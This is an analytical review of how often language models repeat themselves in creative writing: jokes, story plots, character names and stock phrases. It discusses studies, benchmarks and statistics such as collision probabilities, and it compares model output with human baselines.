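The evidence for the premise about short questions is strong. The comparison between lists and creative choices is plausible for a character's name, but less so for a punch line, which has to fit a particular setup and can't simply come from a stock of familiar examples. It is also unclear whether the concentration persists in a longer text. Each word a model writes changes the probabilities of the next, so an odd opening could lead to an odd name. Users also supply their own details, and two people rarely ask for exactly the same story.

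If a story depends on five independent choices, their entropies add up. At 1.5 bits per choice, the total is 7.5 bits, equivalent to the variety of 181 equally common stories. At 4.5 bits per choice, the total is 22.5 bits, or about 6 million stories. A hundred stories from the narrower source could therefore be mostly different combinations, even though they reuse the same few names and settings. If the choices depend on one another, as when a lighthouse setting makes a lonely keeper and a storm more likely, the stories will be even more alike.

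Three tests can show whether tail collapse occurs in creative work. Researchers first need a unit to count that two readers could agree is the same in two texts, such as the main character's name, the basic idea of a joke or the way a story ends. Almost every story matches if the unit is as broad as "somebody wants something", and almost none do if it is the exact wording. Embedding similarity isn't enough by itself, because it can be high even for metaphors with different ideas.

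The counts must also be more concentrated than in a human baseline of the same size. Otherwise, a popular answer might just be a cliché that people use as often as models do.

Finally, the popular answers must overlap across models, because otherwise readers could still find variety by switching models. Overlap also needs a reference point. When Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers to a request, these came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the figure would be 1 if no two models wrote alike and about 22 if all the models' answers were completely interchangeable. The models therefore overlap somewhat, but this result doesn't show whether 25 human writers with 50 attempts each would overlap less.

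## Repetition in jokes

Of all creative writing, a short joke is the most like a list answer, because researchers can count it as one item. In the best-known count, from January 2023, the same 25 jokes made up more than 90% of those ChatGPT told. Nobody seems to have published an equally large count for models from 2025 or 2026, but smaller tests suggest that newer models still favor some of the same jokes. There is very little evidence about how often people would tell the same jokes as each other.

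### The same 25 jokes

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT, which then ran on a version of GPT-3.5, for a joke roughly a thousand times over ten days and collected 1,008 jokes. They used ten wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and started a new conversation for each request so that earlier jokes couldn't influence later ones. The wording made little difference, except that "do you know any good jokes?" sometimes produced several jokes at once.

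Removing exact duplicates left 348 responses. Ignoring differences in formatting and in opening phrases such as "How about this one" left 128. Jentzsch and Kersting then grouped different wordings of the same pun. For example, one bicycle fell over and another couldn't stand up by itself, but both were "two-tired". They ended up with 25 frequent jokes.

| Joke | Times told | Share |
|---|---|---|
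| A scarecrow wins an award for being outstanding in his field | 140 | 13.9% |
| A tomato turns red on seeing the salad dressing | 122 | 12.1% |
| A math book is sad because of its many problems | 121 | 12.0% |
| Scientists don't trust atoms, which make up everything | 119 | 11.8% |
| A cookie sees the doctor because it feels crumbly | 79 | 7.8% |
| The next 20 jokes | 339 | 33.6% |
| All other jokes | 88 | 8.7% |

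The paper says that the top four made up more than half of the total, but by its own counts they made up 49.8%.

All 25 jokes in the main group were old ones that Jentzsch and Kersting found word for word on the web. About half of the other jokes were altered versions of these, and some of the changes ruined the joke. In one, a man put his money in a blender because "he wanted to make time fly", which is the punch line of a joke about a watch.

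Based on these counts, the chance that two requests both produce the scarecrow joke is 140/1,008 × 139/1,007, or 1.9%. Adding up the chances for all 25 jokes gives a 7.6% chance, or about one in 13, that two requests produce the same joke. If the 88 other jokes were all different, someone who asked for a joke in five separate conversations would have about a 55% chance of hearing a repeated joke.

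ChatGPT's jokes still varied much more than the one-word answers in Parikh's census, where two answers to "Name a tree" would match about 90% of the time. No single joke dominated, but ChatGPT rarely told one outside a small set.

### Signs of repetition in later models

*The Last Laugh* describes a January 2024 test that used the prompt "what is the single funniest joke you can create?" GPT-4 replied with the atoms joke and GPT-3.5 with the scarecrow joke. In November 2025, Axios asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok for the funniest joke they knew, and reported that the chatbots "copied each other". But asking for the funniest joke is a poor test of variety, because a person with a favorite joke would also give the same answer every time.

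The prompt "Tell me a funny joke" is a better test. *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* reports that OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered it with the atoms joke. If each model had drawn its joke at random in the proportions that Jentzsch and Kersting found, the chance of all three matching would have been less than 1%. The newer models may therefore favor one joke more strongly than ChatGPT did in 2023. But this was an informal test with one answer per model, and people are more likely to write about a match than about three different jokes.

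In the same test, each model also gave five more jokes. Only one joke appeared on more than one list, when Claude and Gemini both wrote that skeletons don't fight because they don't have the guts. The models' first jokes therefore overlapped much more than their next five. By contrast, in the one-word answers, models that avoided the favorite tended to give the same second choice.

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten answers to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model fine-tuned with the standard method. Four are about a chicken at a séance, three are about atoms, and the other three are all different. Nine of the 45 possible pairs match, a collision probability of 20%. Ten examples are too few for a reliable estimate, and the paper uses them to illustrate the problem its own training method is meant to solve. That method produced more varied jokes,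 but some of them hardly work as jokes, such as one about not putting clothes under trees because "It's not safe from the squirrels!"

### When two jokes are the same

All these counts depend on which jokes are treated as the same. AlgorithmWatch points out that people can express one meaning in countless ways, and that identical phrases can have different meanings. For example, two different chicken jokes share the punch line "to get to the other side". When the chicken crosses the road, the phrase gives an ordinary reason, which is why the joke is funny. In the séance joke, it refers to the afterlife.

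Changing the nouns causes the opposite problem. ChatGPT sometimes told the math book joke about a physics book, and it once replaced the chicken with a duck in the joke about getting to the "other slide" at the playground. Anyone who knew the original would gain almost nothing from these versions. They count as the same joke if jokes are compared by their double meaning rather than their wording.

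Jokes that share a setup but not a pun are harder to group. ChatGPT's top 25 included three chicken jokes and four about a visit to the doctor: the crumbly cookie, a banana that wasn't peeling well, and two computers, one with a virus and one with a byte. The choice of grouping has little effect on the collision probability unless the groups are very broad.

| What counts as a match | Chance that two of ChatGPT's jokes match |
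|---|---|
| The same pun | 7.6% |
| The same pun, or both about a doctor's visit, or both about a chicken | 8.6% |
| The same question-and-answer format | 99.8% |

The last figure is so high because all but one of the 1,008 jokes were a question followed by an answer. For most purposes, repetition is best measured by counting different puns, since a person who has heard the scarecrow joke can still enjoy the tomato joke. But that count misses the repeated format, and somebody who hears twenty such jokes in a row will probably find them repetitive even if no pun comes up twice.

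### How NoveltyBench counts different answers

*NOVELTYBENCH* uses a small language model to decide which answers are the same. Zhang and colleagues labeled 1,100 pairs of model answers by whether someone who had seen one would benefit from the other, and trained the small model on 1,000 of these pairs. On the other 100, its judgments matched the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, or 71% according to an appendix. Standard measures of text similarity did worse.

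The program then sorts a model's answers into groups, one answer at a time. It compares each new answer with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. If one matches, the answer joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one. The score is the number of groups. If the program judged every pair correctly, the ten jokes from the fine-tuned model would score 5.

Across all 1,100 requests in NoveltyBench, average scores ranged from 1.76 out of 10 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.74 for Llama-3.2-1B. Smaller models usually gave more varied answers than larger ones from the same family. The benchmark's online leaderboard lists every score one point higher, but the ranking is the same.

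For the comparison with people, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro each answered 100 of the requests eight times. Their answers were less varied than those of the eight researchers. When the models were given their earlier answers and had to produce a different one, their answers were about as varied as the researchers'.

None of these scores is for jokes alone. The paper opens with the example "Tell me a joke", and Zhang and colleagues say that the next five people you ask would very likely give five different answers, but they did not measure this. For five people to have a 90% chance of telling five different jokes, each pair would need to have about a 1% chance of telling the same one. People would then be much more varied than ChatGPT was in 2023, but nobody knows whether they are.

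*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used the same grouping method on newer models, with 64 answers to each of 100 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each averaged 2.8 different answers out of 64. GPT-5.4 averaged 5.5, GPT-5-nano 6.0 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B 18.1. These averages show that models from 2026 still repeat themselves a lot, but they also cover many kinds of request, so they don't show how often the models repeat a joke.

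In one of the study's examples, Qwen3-8B was asked for a dad joke, and a second model advised it to tell an anecdote about one person's awkward moment and to avoid clichés. Qwen3-8B still told the well-known joke about the scarecrow. Albalak and colleagues picked this as the least creative of 64 answers, so it isn't typical, but it shows that advice to be original doesn't always work.

### Asking for a joke about something

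Asking for a joke about a specific topic might produce more variety than simply asking for a joke. Jentzsch and Kersting tried a few topics by hand, and ChatGPT gave different answers when they repeated a request for a joke about machine learning. In these jokes, one algorithm crossed the road to reach the other side of its training data, another was pessimistic because of its "negative bias", and a neural network needed therapy for overfitting. The jokes still used a question-and-answer format, and Jentzsch and Kersting thought they didn't quite work. They noticed that jokes were more likely to lack a comic element when the topic was further from familiar jokes.

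The organizers of the MWAHAHA contest relied on the same effect. According to Tikhonov and Ivanov, they restricted what the jokes could be about to push models beyond memorized material.

Specifying a topic reduces repetition less when the topic has its own stock joke. In October 2025, a blogger at Midwest Frontier AI asked ChatGPT for a joke about coffee and received the one in which the coffee "got mugged". That joke made up only 1.8% of the answers in 2023, when the requests didn't specify a topic. One conversation can't show how often the joke comes up now, but the same joke is also the standard example in research on verbalized sampling.

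When users supply the topics, variety can be measured across many topics or within one. A hundred people who each ask for a joke on a different topic will probably get many different jokes, but much of that variety comes from the users' choice of topics. If they all ask about coffee, they may get the same joke. Measuring variety within one topic is the better test of the model, and nobody seems to have done it on a large scale with a human comparison.

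Assigning the model a character may not help much either. In *Persona Generators* (2026), researchers asked simulated people to tell jokes, mainly using the open model Gemma 3 27B. Characters created in standard ways told jokes that clustered around a few formats. Characters designed to be as different as possible had a wider range of humor, including dry and dark jokes. The researchers based these findings on reading the jokes and on embeddings, and didn't count how often particular jokes recurred.

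### Remembered jokes and invented jokes

People also tell old jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting acknowledge that humans mostly repeat puns they have heard rather than invent new ones on the spot. In *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?* (2025), the psychologist Malte Elson says that people who seem to tell jokes effortlessly draw on an internal archive. It would therefore be unfair to compare a model's answers to "Tell me a joke" with jokes that comedians were paid to invent.

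The fair baseline for that request is jokes people remember. Researchers would ask a thousand people for one joke each, without letting them look anything up or see each other's answers, and group the results by pun. They could then compare the human collision probability with ChatGPT's 7.6%. People would probably repeat jokes less often than ChatGPT, because they learn them from different families, friends and comedians. But they might also share some favorites, and children of the same age in the same town might share many. The eight *NOVELTYBENCH* researchers are the closest existing baseline, but they were too few and too similar to settle the question.

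When a model is asked for a new joke, or one that fits a particular headline or picture, the fair baseline is the jokes people write for the same request. Studies of funniness have collected many such jokes. The *oogiri* websites, for example, have dozens of human replies to a single topic, but Sakabe and colleagues used them to compare how funny the jokes were, not how often the same idea came up.

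In the *New Yorker* contest with the car-wolf drawing, the "hybrid" joke made up a larger share of people's entries than the scarecrow joke did of ChatGPT's jokes. But a single drawing suggests far fewer jokes than an open request does, so this doesn't show that people are more repetitive than ChatGPT. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to collect several thousand captions for the same drawing from a model and count how many mention a hybrid.

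## Repetition in plots and whole stories

Two jokes count as the same if they share a pun, but stories have no equally simple rule. A model almost never writes a story twice in the same words, even when it repeats the plot, so researchers have to compare what happens in the stories. The best evidence shows that models' stories resemble each other more than people's do. The size of the difference is uncertain because the main studies have at most two human stories for each request.

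### Why wording is a poor guide to plot

In Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's answer and had it write 100 endings. None resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, and in 18 he told him to take the second right. In others the policeman walked with him to show the way. Sixteen of the endings used a bakery as a landmark.

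A search for shared phrases would find the bakery but could easily miss the directions, because GPT-4 worded them in many ways. Comparing embeddings of whole stories would make them look similar even if they ended differently, because all 100 are about a lost man and a policeman.

The example doesn't show that people would do better. Kafka was an unusual writer, and if 100 ordinary people finished the story, many of their policemen would probably give directions too.

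### The Sui Generis score

Xu and colleagues devised the Sui Generis score (Latin for "of its own kind") to measure how rarely a model produces a given plot event. They calculate it in four steps:

1. They cut a story into segments of 50 words, or 30 words for condensed plot summaries.
2. They give a model the first segment and have it continue the story 20 times. They do the same with the first two segments, the first three, and so on.
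3. For each segment, GPT-4 checks whether the continuations from earlier points contain a similar event, ignoring names, specific objects and exact dates. Each match is an echo.
4. They convert the share of continuations with an echo into a score, which is higher when echoes are rarer.

If p_ij is the share of continuations from the first j segments that echo segment i, the score for segment i is:

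SG_i = −(Σ 0.9^j ln p_ij) / (Σ 0.9^j), where j runs from 1 to i − 1

The factor 0.9^j gives more weight to echoes that appear when the model has seen less of the story. In one story, a police investigator in 1989 finds a 2016 Toyota Corolla crashed into a lamp post. A later segment reveals an unconscious driver, and many continuations included a driver even when the model had seen only the beginning. The investigator later visits Caltech, where the driver worked as a physicist. That visit appeared in continuations only when the model had seen much more of the story, so it counts as less predictable.

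Suppose the driver appears in the fourth segment, so the model has three chances to produce him early. The table shows the score for some possible numbers of echoes.

| Echoes out of 20, after one, two and three segments | Score |
|---|---|
| 4, 10, 16 | 0.89 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 10.58 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 13.82 |

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so segments without any echo need a substitute value. Xu and colleagues print several scores of 13.82, which the formula would give if zero echoes were treated as a probability of one in a million. Going from 20 echoes to one adds 3 points to a segment's score, while going from one to none adds almost 11. A story's average score therefore depends mostly on how many of its events the model never produced in 20 attempts.

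The experiment used 50 prompts from Reddit and 50 television plots from Wikipedia, each with a human version, a GPT-4 version and a Llama 3 70B version. The human stories scored significantly higher than the models' stories, and more than 6 points higher than Llama's. Xu and colleagues also scored 40 of Llama's stories against continuations by GPT-4. The scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts, so the two models were repeating many of the same events.

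The score also correlated moderately (0.55) with how surprising four readers, on average, found each segment of nine Llama stories.

But Xu and colleagues compared human stories only with continuations by models, which leaves a serious gap in the comparison with people. A high score means that models rarely produce what the person wrote, not that other people rarely would. If a hundred Reddit users used the same idea and GPT-4 never did, all hundred stories would score high. The researchers also limited the continuations to the most probable words, which probably made the models' plots look more predictable and the human plots less predictable.

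### Which of two stories is closer to a third?

Thennal D K and Hatzel compared human stories with each other as well as with models' stories. They took 44 prompts from Reddit and, for each, two human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. Ten models then wrote two stories per prompt. Four were leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three were mid-sized open models, and three were versions of the small OLMo 3 7B from different stages of post-training.

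Each comparison used a reference story and two candidates written for the same prompt. The judge chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference's. When one candidate came from the same author or model as the reference, it would be chosen half the time if the shared source made no difference.

For the largest comparison, GPT-5 summarized each story's theme, events and outcome, and the researchers compared embeddings of these summaries to match a reference story with another story. References by the larger models were matched to a story by the same model about 80% to 90% of the time, except for Kimi K2.5's, at 73.9%. Human references were matched to the other human story only 30.8% of the time. When the reference was by a model and the choice was between a human story and a model's, the human story was the match 9% to 17% of the time.

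People also judged 100 of the triplets. One person in India and one in Nigeria read each triplet, and they chose the same candidate 86% of the time. In 64 of the triplets, one candidate was more closely connected to the reference than the other.

| Reference by | Candidates by | Triplets | Readers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Another person or a model | 11 | The model, 73% |
| A model | The same model or a person | 7 | The same model, 100% |
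| A model | A different model or a person | 28 | The different model, 91% |
| A model | The same model or a different one | 18 | The same model, 89% |

The result for different models is strong, since readers preferred the other model's story to the human one in 51 of 56 judgments. Even the seven triplets in the second row are hard to explain by luck, because the chance of seven coin tosses all coming up heads is 1 in 128.

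The result in the first row is much weaker. The two readers agreed on all 11 triplets and chose the model's story in eight, but random choice would give eight or more about 11% of the time. The evidence that people's stories are closer to a model's than to each other therefore comes mainly from the automatic measures. These agreed with the human readers fairly well, and the embeddings matched them in 82% of judgments.

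### The average story

Two human stories can each resemble a model's story more than they resemble each other. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest this happens because the leading models converge on an average story. If stories were points on a line, with one person's at −10, another's at 10 and a model's at 0, the human stories would be 20 apart, but each would be only 10 from the model's. A second model's story at 1 would be very close to the first model's, and still closer to each human story than the human stories are to each other.

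"Average" here describes where a story lies among other people's stories, not how good it is.

The researchers found some support for this in a second comparison, which GPT-5 judged, keeping only the triplets on which it reported the highest confidence. When the competing story came from one of the four leading models, GPT-5 matched a human reference to the other human story 6.8% of the time. This rose to 21.6% with the mid-sized models and 50% with the OLMo 7B models. Their explanation is that the small models wrote stories unlike anything people wrote, so a human reference was equally far from both candidates.

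Discarding the uncertain cases probably made these differences look larger, though the same trends appeared when those cases were included. The convergence could also simply reflect different uses of the prompt. A writer on Reddit may treat it as a starting point and take the story somewhere unexpected, while a model asked to write a story "based on" the prompt may develop its premise directly. Two writers who depart from the prompt in different directions would then both be closer to the model's story than to each other's.

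### Asking for a different story

Thennal D K and Hatzel also tried to make the models' stories more varied. They had the models take turns writing for the same prompt, showed each one all the earlier stories by any of the models, and told it to be as different from them as possible. A model's stories then matched its own earlier ones less often, but the models' stories remained much closer to each other than to the human stories.

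Raising the temperature reduced repetition in only one model, the version of OLMo 3 7B that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning. Going from 0.2 to 1 cut the rate at which its stories matched one another from 99.2% to 76.9%. Temperature had little effect on the preference-tuned versions. The test covered only the OLMo 7B models, so it is weaker evidence about leading models. In a separate test on two open models, letting them reason before writing made little difference.

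The instruction to be different may have had some effect that these results don't capture, because a triplet records only which of two stories is closer. If all the models' stories became twice as different from one another but stayed closer to each other than to the human stories, many of the results would barely change. A similar approach worked well on NoveltyBench's shorter requests, but it may work less well for stories, since a model can change the characters and setting while keeping the same sequence of events.

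### Recurring choices in longer fiction

A 300-word story has little room for subplots or flashbacks. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) studied longer stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words, in *StoryScope*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash work out a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published human stories. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each wrote one story per prompt. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether it had subplots and how its main conflict ended.

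| Feature | Human stories | Models' stories |
|---|---|---|
| Conveys emotion mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Ends with inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Treats protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Refers to specific works by name | 47% | 24% |

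A frightened character in a model's story is likely to have a tight chest and cold sweat, while a human author might just write that she was afraid. Two randomly chosen model stories would both convey emotion mainly through bodily reactions about 66% of the time, compared with 14% for two human stories.

The table exaggerates the overall difference, because its features are among the 30 or so that best separate people from models. GPT-5.1 had also built the original list of questions by looking for differences between versions of the same story. Across all the narrative features, human stories were only about a fifth more spread out than models' stories. On average, they were 33.2 units from the center of the human collection, while models' stories were 27.4 units from the center of their own model's collection. The human center was on average only 6.6 units from the models' centers, much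 less than the spread within each collection, so the collections overlap heavily.

A program that used only narrative features could usually tell human stories from models' stories, scoring 93.2 out of 100. The models were harder to tell apart, especially Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, and the program scored 68.4 when it had to identify the exact source. Claude was the most recognizable model. The events in its stories escalated less than those in any other model's, and its stories tended to have quiet endings and epilogues. GPT-5.4 often used gossip to advance its plots.

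Since each model wrote only one story per prompt, the study can't show how often a model repeats a plot when it gets the same prompt again. Much of the variety in the models' collections also came from the prompts, which were based on human stories.

### Formulas in genre fiction

People repeat plots too, especially in genre fiction. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this in 100 popular Chinese web novels, including fantasy, romance and time-travel stories. They adapted a method from the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp, who in 1928 described folktales as sequences of 31 standard plot steps, such as a villain's crime or the hero's departure. Their version has 34 steps, including one for the "golden finger", a special power or advantage that the hero suddenly acquires.

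For each of six kinds of plot, at least 60% of the sampled human passages followed a common pattern. A battle, for instance, usually moved from an opening situation to a fight and then to victory or defeat. A model that follows such a pattern may simply be writing in the genre.

Ma and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Doubao-pro each continue the same opening five times. Doubao used only two sequences of steps in its five continuations, and those differed by a single step. DeepSeek and Qwen each produced five different sequences. Ma and colleagues conclude that all three models relied on much the same battle-centered plot, but by their own labels only two of the 15 continuations contained all three parts of the battle pattern. The experiment is mainly evidence that Doubao repeated itself. It included no human continuations for comparison, and a single opening can't show whether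 repetition differs between genres.

### Do prompts, popular stories or model judges explain the gap?

A shared prompt makes everyone's stories more alike. Xu and colleagues found that prompts that led GPT-4 to write predictable stories tended to do the same for people, with a correlation of 0.48. But shared prompts can't explain why models' stories were more alike than people's in the Reddit comparison, since both had the same prompts. Thennal D K and Hatzel also tried triplets of stories from three different prompts. The models' stories were still closer to each other, but the difference shrank, and human stories were closer up to 31.9% of the time.

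Stories also seem to repeat when the prompt gives no premise. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that lighthouses appeared in half of its 20,000 generated stories. Its printed example is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's response to "write a story."

The choice of human stories is a bigger problem. Reddit users probably upvote stories that surprise them, so two popular stories may differ more than two typical ones. Nobody selected the models' stories this way. The human stories in the *StoryScope* study were also selected, by editors who may have preferred unusual plots.

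Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, show how much a comparison between a model and people can depend on the choice of human writing. They had the open model OLMo 32B continue stories from *The New Yorker*, from guided writing workshops and from a website where anyone can publish. About 41% of sentences in the *New Yorker* stories expressed surprise, curiosity or conflict, compared with 23% to 27% in the other two groups. The gap between the model and people was largest for *The New Yorker*. The fully trained model wrote in nearly the same style for all three groups, so much of the variation in the gap came from the human writing. The study measured changes of topic, emotion and style, not plot, but its results suggest that comparisons of plots could also depend heavily on which human stories are used.

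Model judges could be responding to style rather than plot. This is a reasonable concern about GPT-5's direct judgments of the Reddit stories, because its instructions asked it to compare tone, setting and style along with plot. The embedding measure is less vulnerable because it used summaries of theme, events and outcome. If GPT-5 summarized unusual stories in conventional terms, the human stories would look more alike and the gap would narrow. Thennal D K and Hatzel also tested a smaller judge, which they had trained on GPT-5's choices, using summaries instead of full stories. Its agreement with human readers fell only from 77% to 76%.

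Editing the models' prose also had little effect in the *StoryScope* study. Russell and colleagues had Gemini remove clichés, overwrought phrases and unnecessary explanations from 278 of its own stories. The program that used narrative features still recognized the edited stories, and its score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. Style therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the similarity.

### Is the long tail of plots missing?

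To show tail collapse in stories, a study would need to use a unit that readers can agree on, and find both overlap between models and more concentration than in a human collection of the same size.

The best units so far are specific questions about a story, such as how its conflict ends. In the *StoryScope* study, two people answered such questions about 12 stories with an agreement score of 0.74. In a study by Xu and colleagues, four people judged whether pairs of plot segments matched and agreed much less, at 0.33. People agree well on triplets, but triplets can't show how many different plots a collection contains.

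There is strong evidence that different models write overlapping stories. Readers nearly always found a model's story closer to another model's than to a person's, and Llama's plot events often appeared in GPT-4's continuations. Switching models would probably change how a story is told more than what happens in it.

It is still unknown whether the rare plots have nearly disappeared. Two human stories per prompt are enough to estimate how similar a typical pair is, but detecting rare plots requires many stories for the same prompt. The nearest substitute is Russell and colleagues' measure of rarity, a story's average distance from the 25 stories most like it. By this measure, 24.7% of human stories were among the rarest tenth, compared with 7.1% of models' stories. Some of that difference arises because models wrote five sixths of the collection, so each human story had fewer other human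 stories to resemble.

Even so, a fall from 10% to 7.1% is moderate. The rarest 1% of the test stories included 42 by people and 41 by models. Some models also wrote many more rare stories than others. Kimi K2.5 wrote 135 of the 827 stories in the rarest tenth, close to the 138 expected if all six sources had equal shares, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only 66.

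## Repetition in names, characters and phrases

Models repeat character names heavily. Repeated names are easier to count than repeated plots, because anyone can see whether two characters are both called Elias. Names are the closest thing in fiction to the one-word answers in the list experiments. Stock phrases are almost as easy to count, but kinds of character are harder, because someone has to decide which kind each character is.

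### Elara, Elias and Leo

For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five things in a fixed order, given either as small pictures or as a list of words. The total of 20 counts a model again if it was also tested with pictures or with its reasoning mode on. There were ten underlying models, most of them small, plus a retrained version of one of them.

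When the models were free to choose names, 18% of the named characters in the English stories were called Elara, 12% Tiber and 7.5% Leo. Only Google's Gemma 3 used Tiber often.

The study's measure of repetition, the Slop Ratio, is a collision probability. ("Slop" is slang for the stale material that AI produces in bulk.) If a name occurs c times among N named characters, then:

Slop Ratio = Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1)), summed over all the names

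Suppose ten characters include four Elaras, two Eliases and four people with unique names. The Elaras form 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs that share a name, the Eliases form 2 × 1 = 2, and the unique names form none. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs in total, so two characters picked at random would share a name about 16% of the time (14/90).

The models averaged 7.3%, the score that about 14 equally common names would produce. This average excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely named its characters. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored highest, at 18.8%, and named 75 characters Elias in about 200 stories. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 13.5% when given a list of words but only 1.4% when given pictures, so the form of a request can greatly affect repetition. Letting models reason first didn't reduce it.

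### Do people reuse names as much?

Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the models' character names with official records of real people's names, not with names in human fiction. In French, 16.6% of the models' named characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies born in France in 2020. But authors don't name characters the way parents name babies, and people who write fantasy stories may well share some favorite names.

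*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* makes a closer comparison between stories written by models and stories people posted on Reddit. Four models each wrote 5,000 stories in response to requests such as "Write a story." Elias appeared in 26.5% of these stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. In the 272,600 Reddit stories, Elias appeared in 50, Mara in 110 and Elara in three. The table shows how often each word occurred per million words, with 2,700 recent novels for comparison.

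| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

These numbers show that the models didn't pick up their favorite names simply by copying popular fiction, but not that human writers choose more varied names, because the researchers chose the words for being common in the models' stories. Human writers may have favorites of their own that this comparison would miss, though it would be surprising if any name appeared in a quarter of the Reddit stories. To compare the variety of names, someone would have to calculate the collision probability for all the names in those stories.

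### What happens when names are banned

Telling a model to avoid certain names can lead it to repeat others instead. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. Gemma replaced Tiber with Hemlock, which it used 44 times, and Qwen 3.6 replaced Elara with Zog. The researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another.

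Banning a model's favorite choice leaves the remaining options as uneven as before. In the earlier example of a children's story, ruling out the fox would raise the owl's probability from 0.3 to 0.75, making it the new favorite. A ban can also change the kind of name a model produces. Llama 3.3 70B seems to have taken the list as a hint that names mattered, and it began naming far more characters, including 78 called Zorvath.

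To measure the balloon effect, the researchers split the Slop Ratio into two parts. One comes from known names, those that made up at least 2% of a model's names before any intervention, and the other comes from all other names.

| Method | Known names | Other names | Total | Names found in US records (English stories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 52% |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 20% |
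| Reviewer that rejects overused names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 38% |
| Drafting, checking and rejecting | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 44% |

After the ban, total name repetition fell by more than three quarters, even though repetition of other names rose sevenfold. This contradicts the paper's claim that the replacement names concentrate "just as heavily" as the banned ones. The larger problem with the ban was that models used more invented names. In German, the share of names found in official records fell from 43% to 9%.

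A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Repetition rose in 13 of the 20 models, although the average change was small enough to be due to chance.

A model's favorite names can change from one version to the next. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine versions of Claude 30 times each for biographies of fictional experts. The name Elena Vasquez, which had replaced an earlier favorite, Elena Rodriguez, appeared in 66% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4 but only 6% of those from Sonnet 4.6. They interpret the decline as deliberate suppression by the developer, which is possible but unproven. The decline also doesn't show that the newer model's names are more varied overall.

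### Drafting, checking and rejecting names

The method in the last row of the table, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues call speculative naming, separates the choice of names from the writing:

1. The model writes the story with placeholders instead of names.
2. It proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each set.
3. A program scores every name by how common it was in the model's ordinary stories or in the stories written so far, whichever is higher.
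4. The program takes the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%. If no set qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest total score.
5. It fills in the names and updates its count, so that a new favorite also becomes harder to choose.

A gentler version makes repeated names less likely instead of rejecting them outright. It multiplies each set's stated probability by e^(−10s), where s is the set's total score. A set with a probability of 0.5 that includes a name with a 20% share gets a weight of 0.5 × e^(−2), or about 0.07. A set with a probability of 0.2 and only new names keeps its weight of 0.2, so the program would choose it about three times as often.

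The strict version cut the average collision probability from 7.3% to 0.4%. Without any checking, choosing among the five sets by their stated probabilities cut it to 0.8%. Checking mattered most for persistent favorites. Without it, Elara remained Qwen 3.5 9B's most common name throughout a run of 209 stories.

The 0.4% also depends on counting Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. The method produced many more surnames than usual, and if only first names count, its score is 1.0%. That is barely better than the 1.1% for the reviewer, a simpler method that extracts the names from a finished story and asks for a rewrite if any has been used too often. The improvement over ordinary naming is still large, but the advantage over the reviewer is doubtful.

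### Phrases that models overuse

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) look for overused phrases by dividing how often a phrase occurs in a model's stories by how often it occurs in human text. They collect about 2,000 stories per model, drop small words such as "against" and "his", and count single words and runs of two or three. To be included in a model's list of overused phrases, a phrase must appear in answers to at least three different prompts. This rule excludes character names that are frequent only because one story repeats them.

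| Gemma 3 12B's word or phrase | Times as common as in human text |
|---|---|
| Elara | 85,513 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
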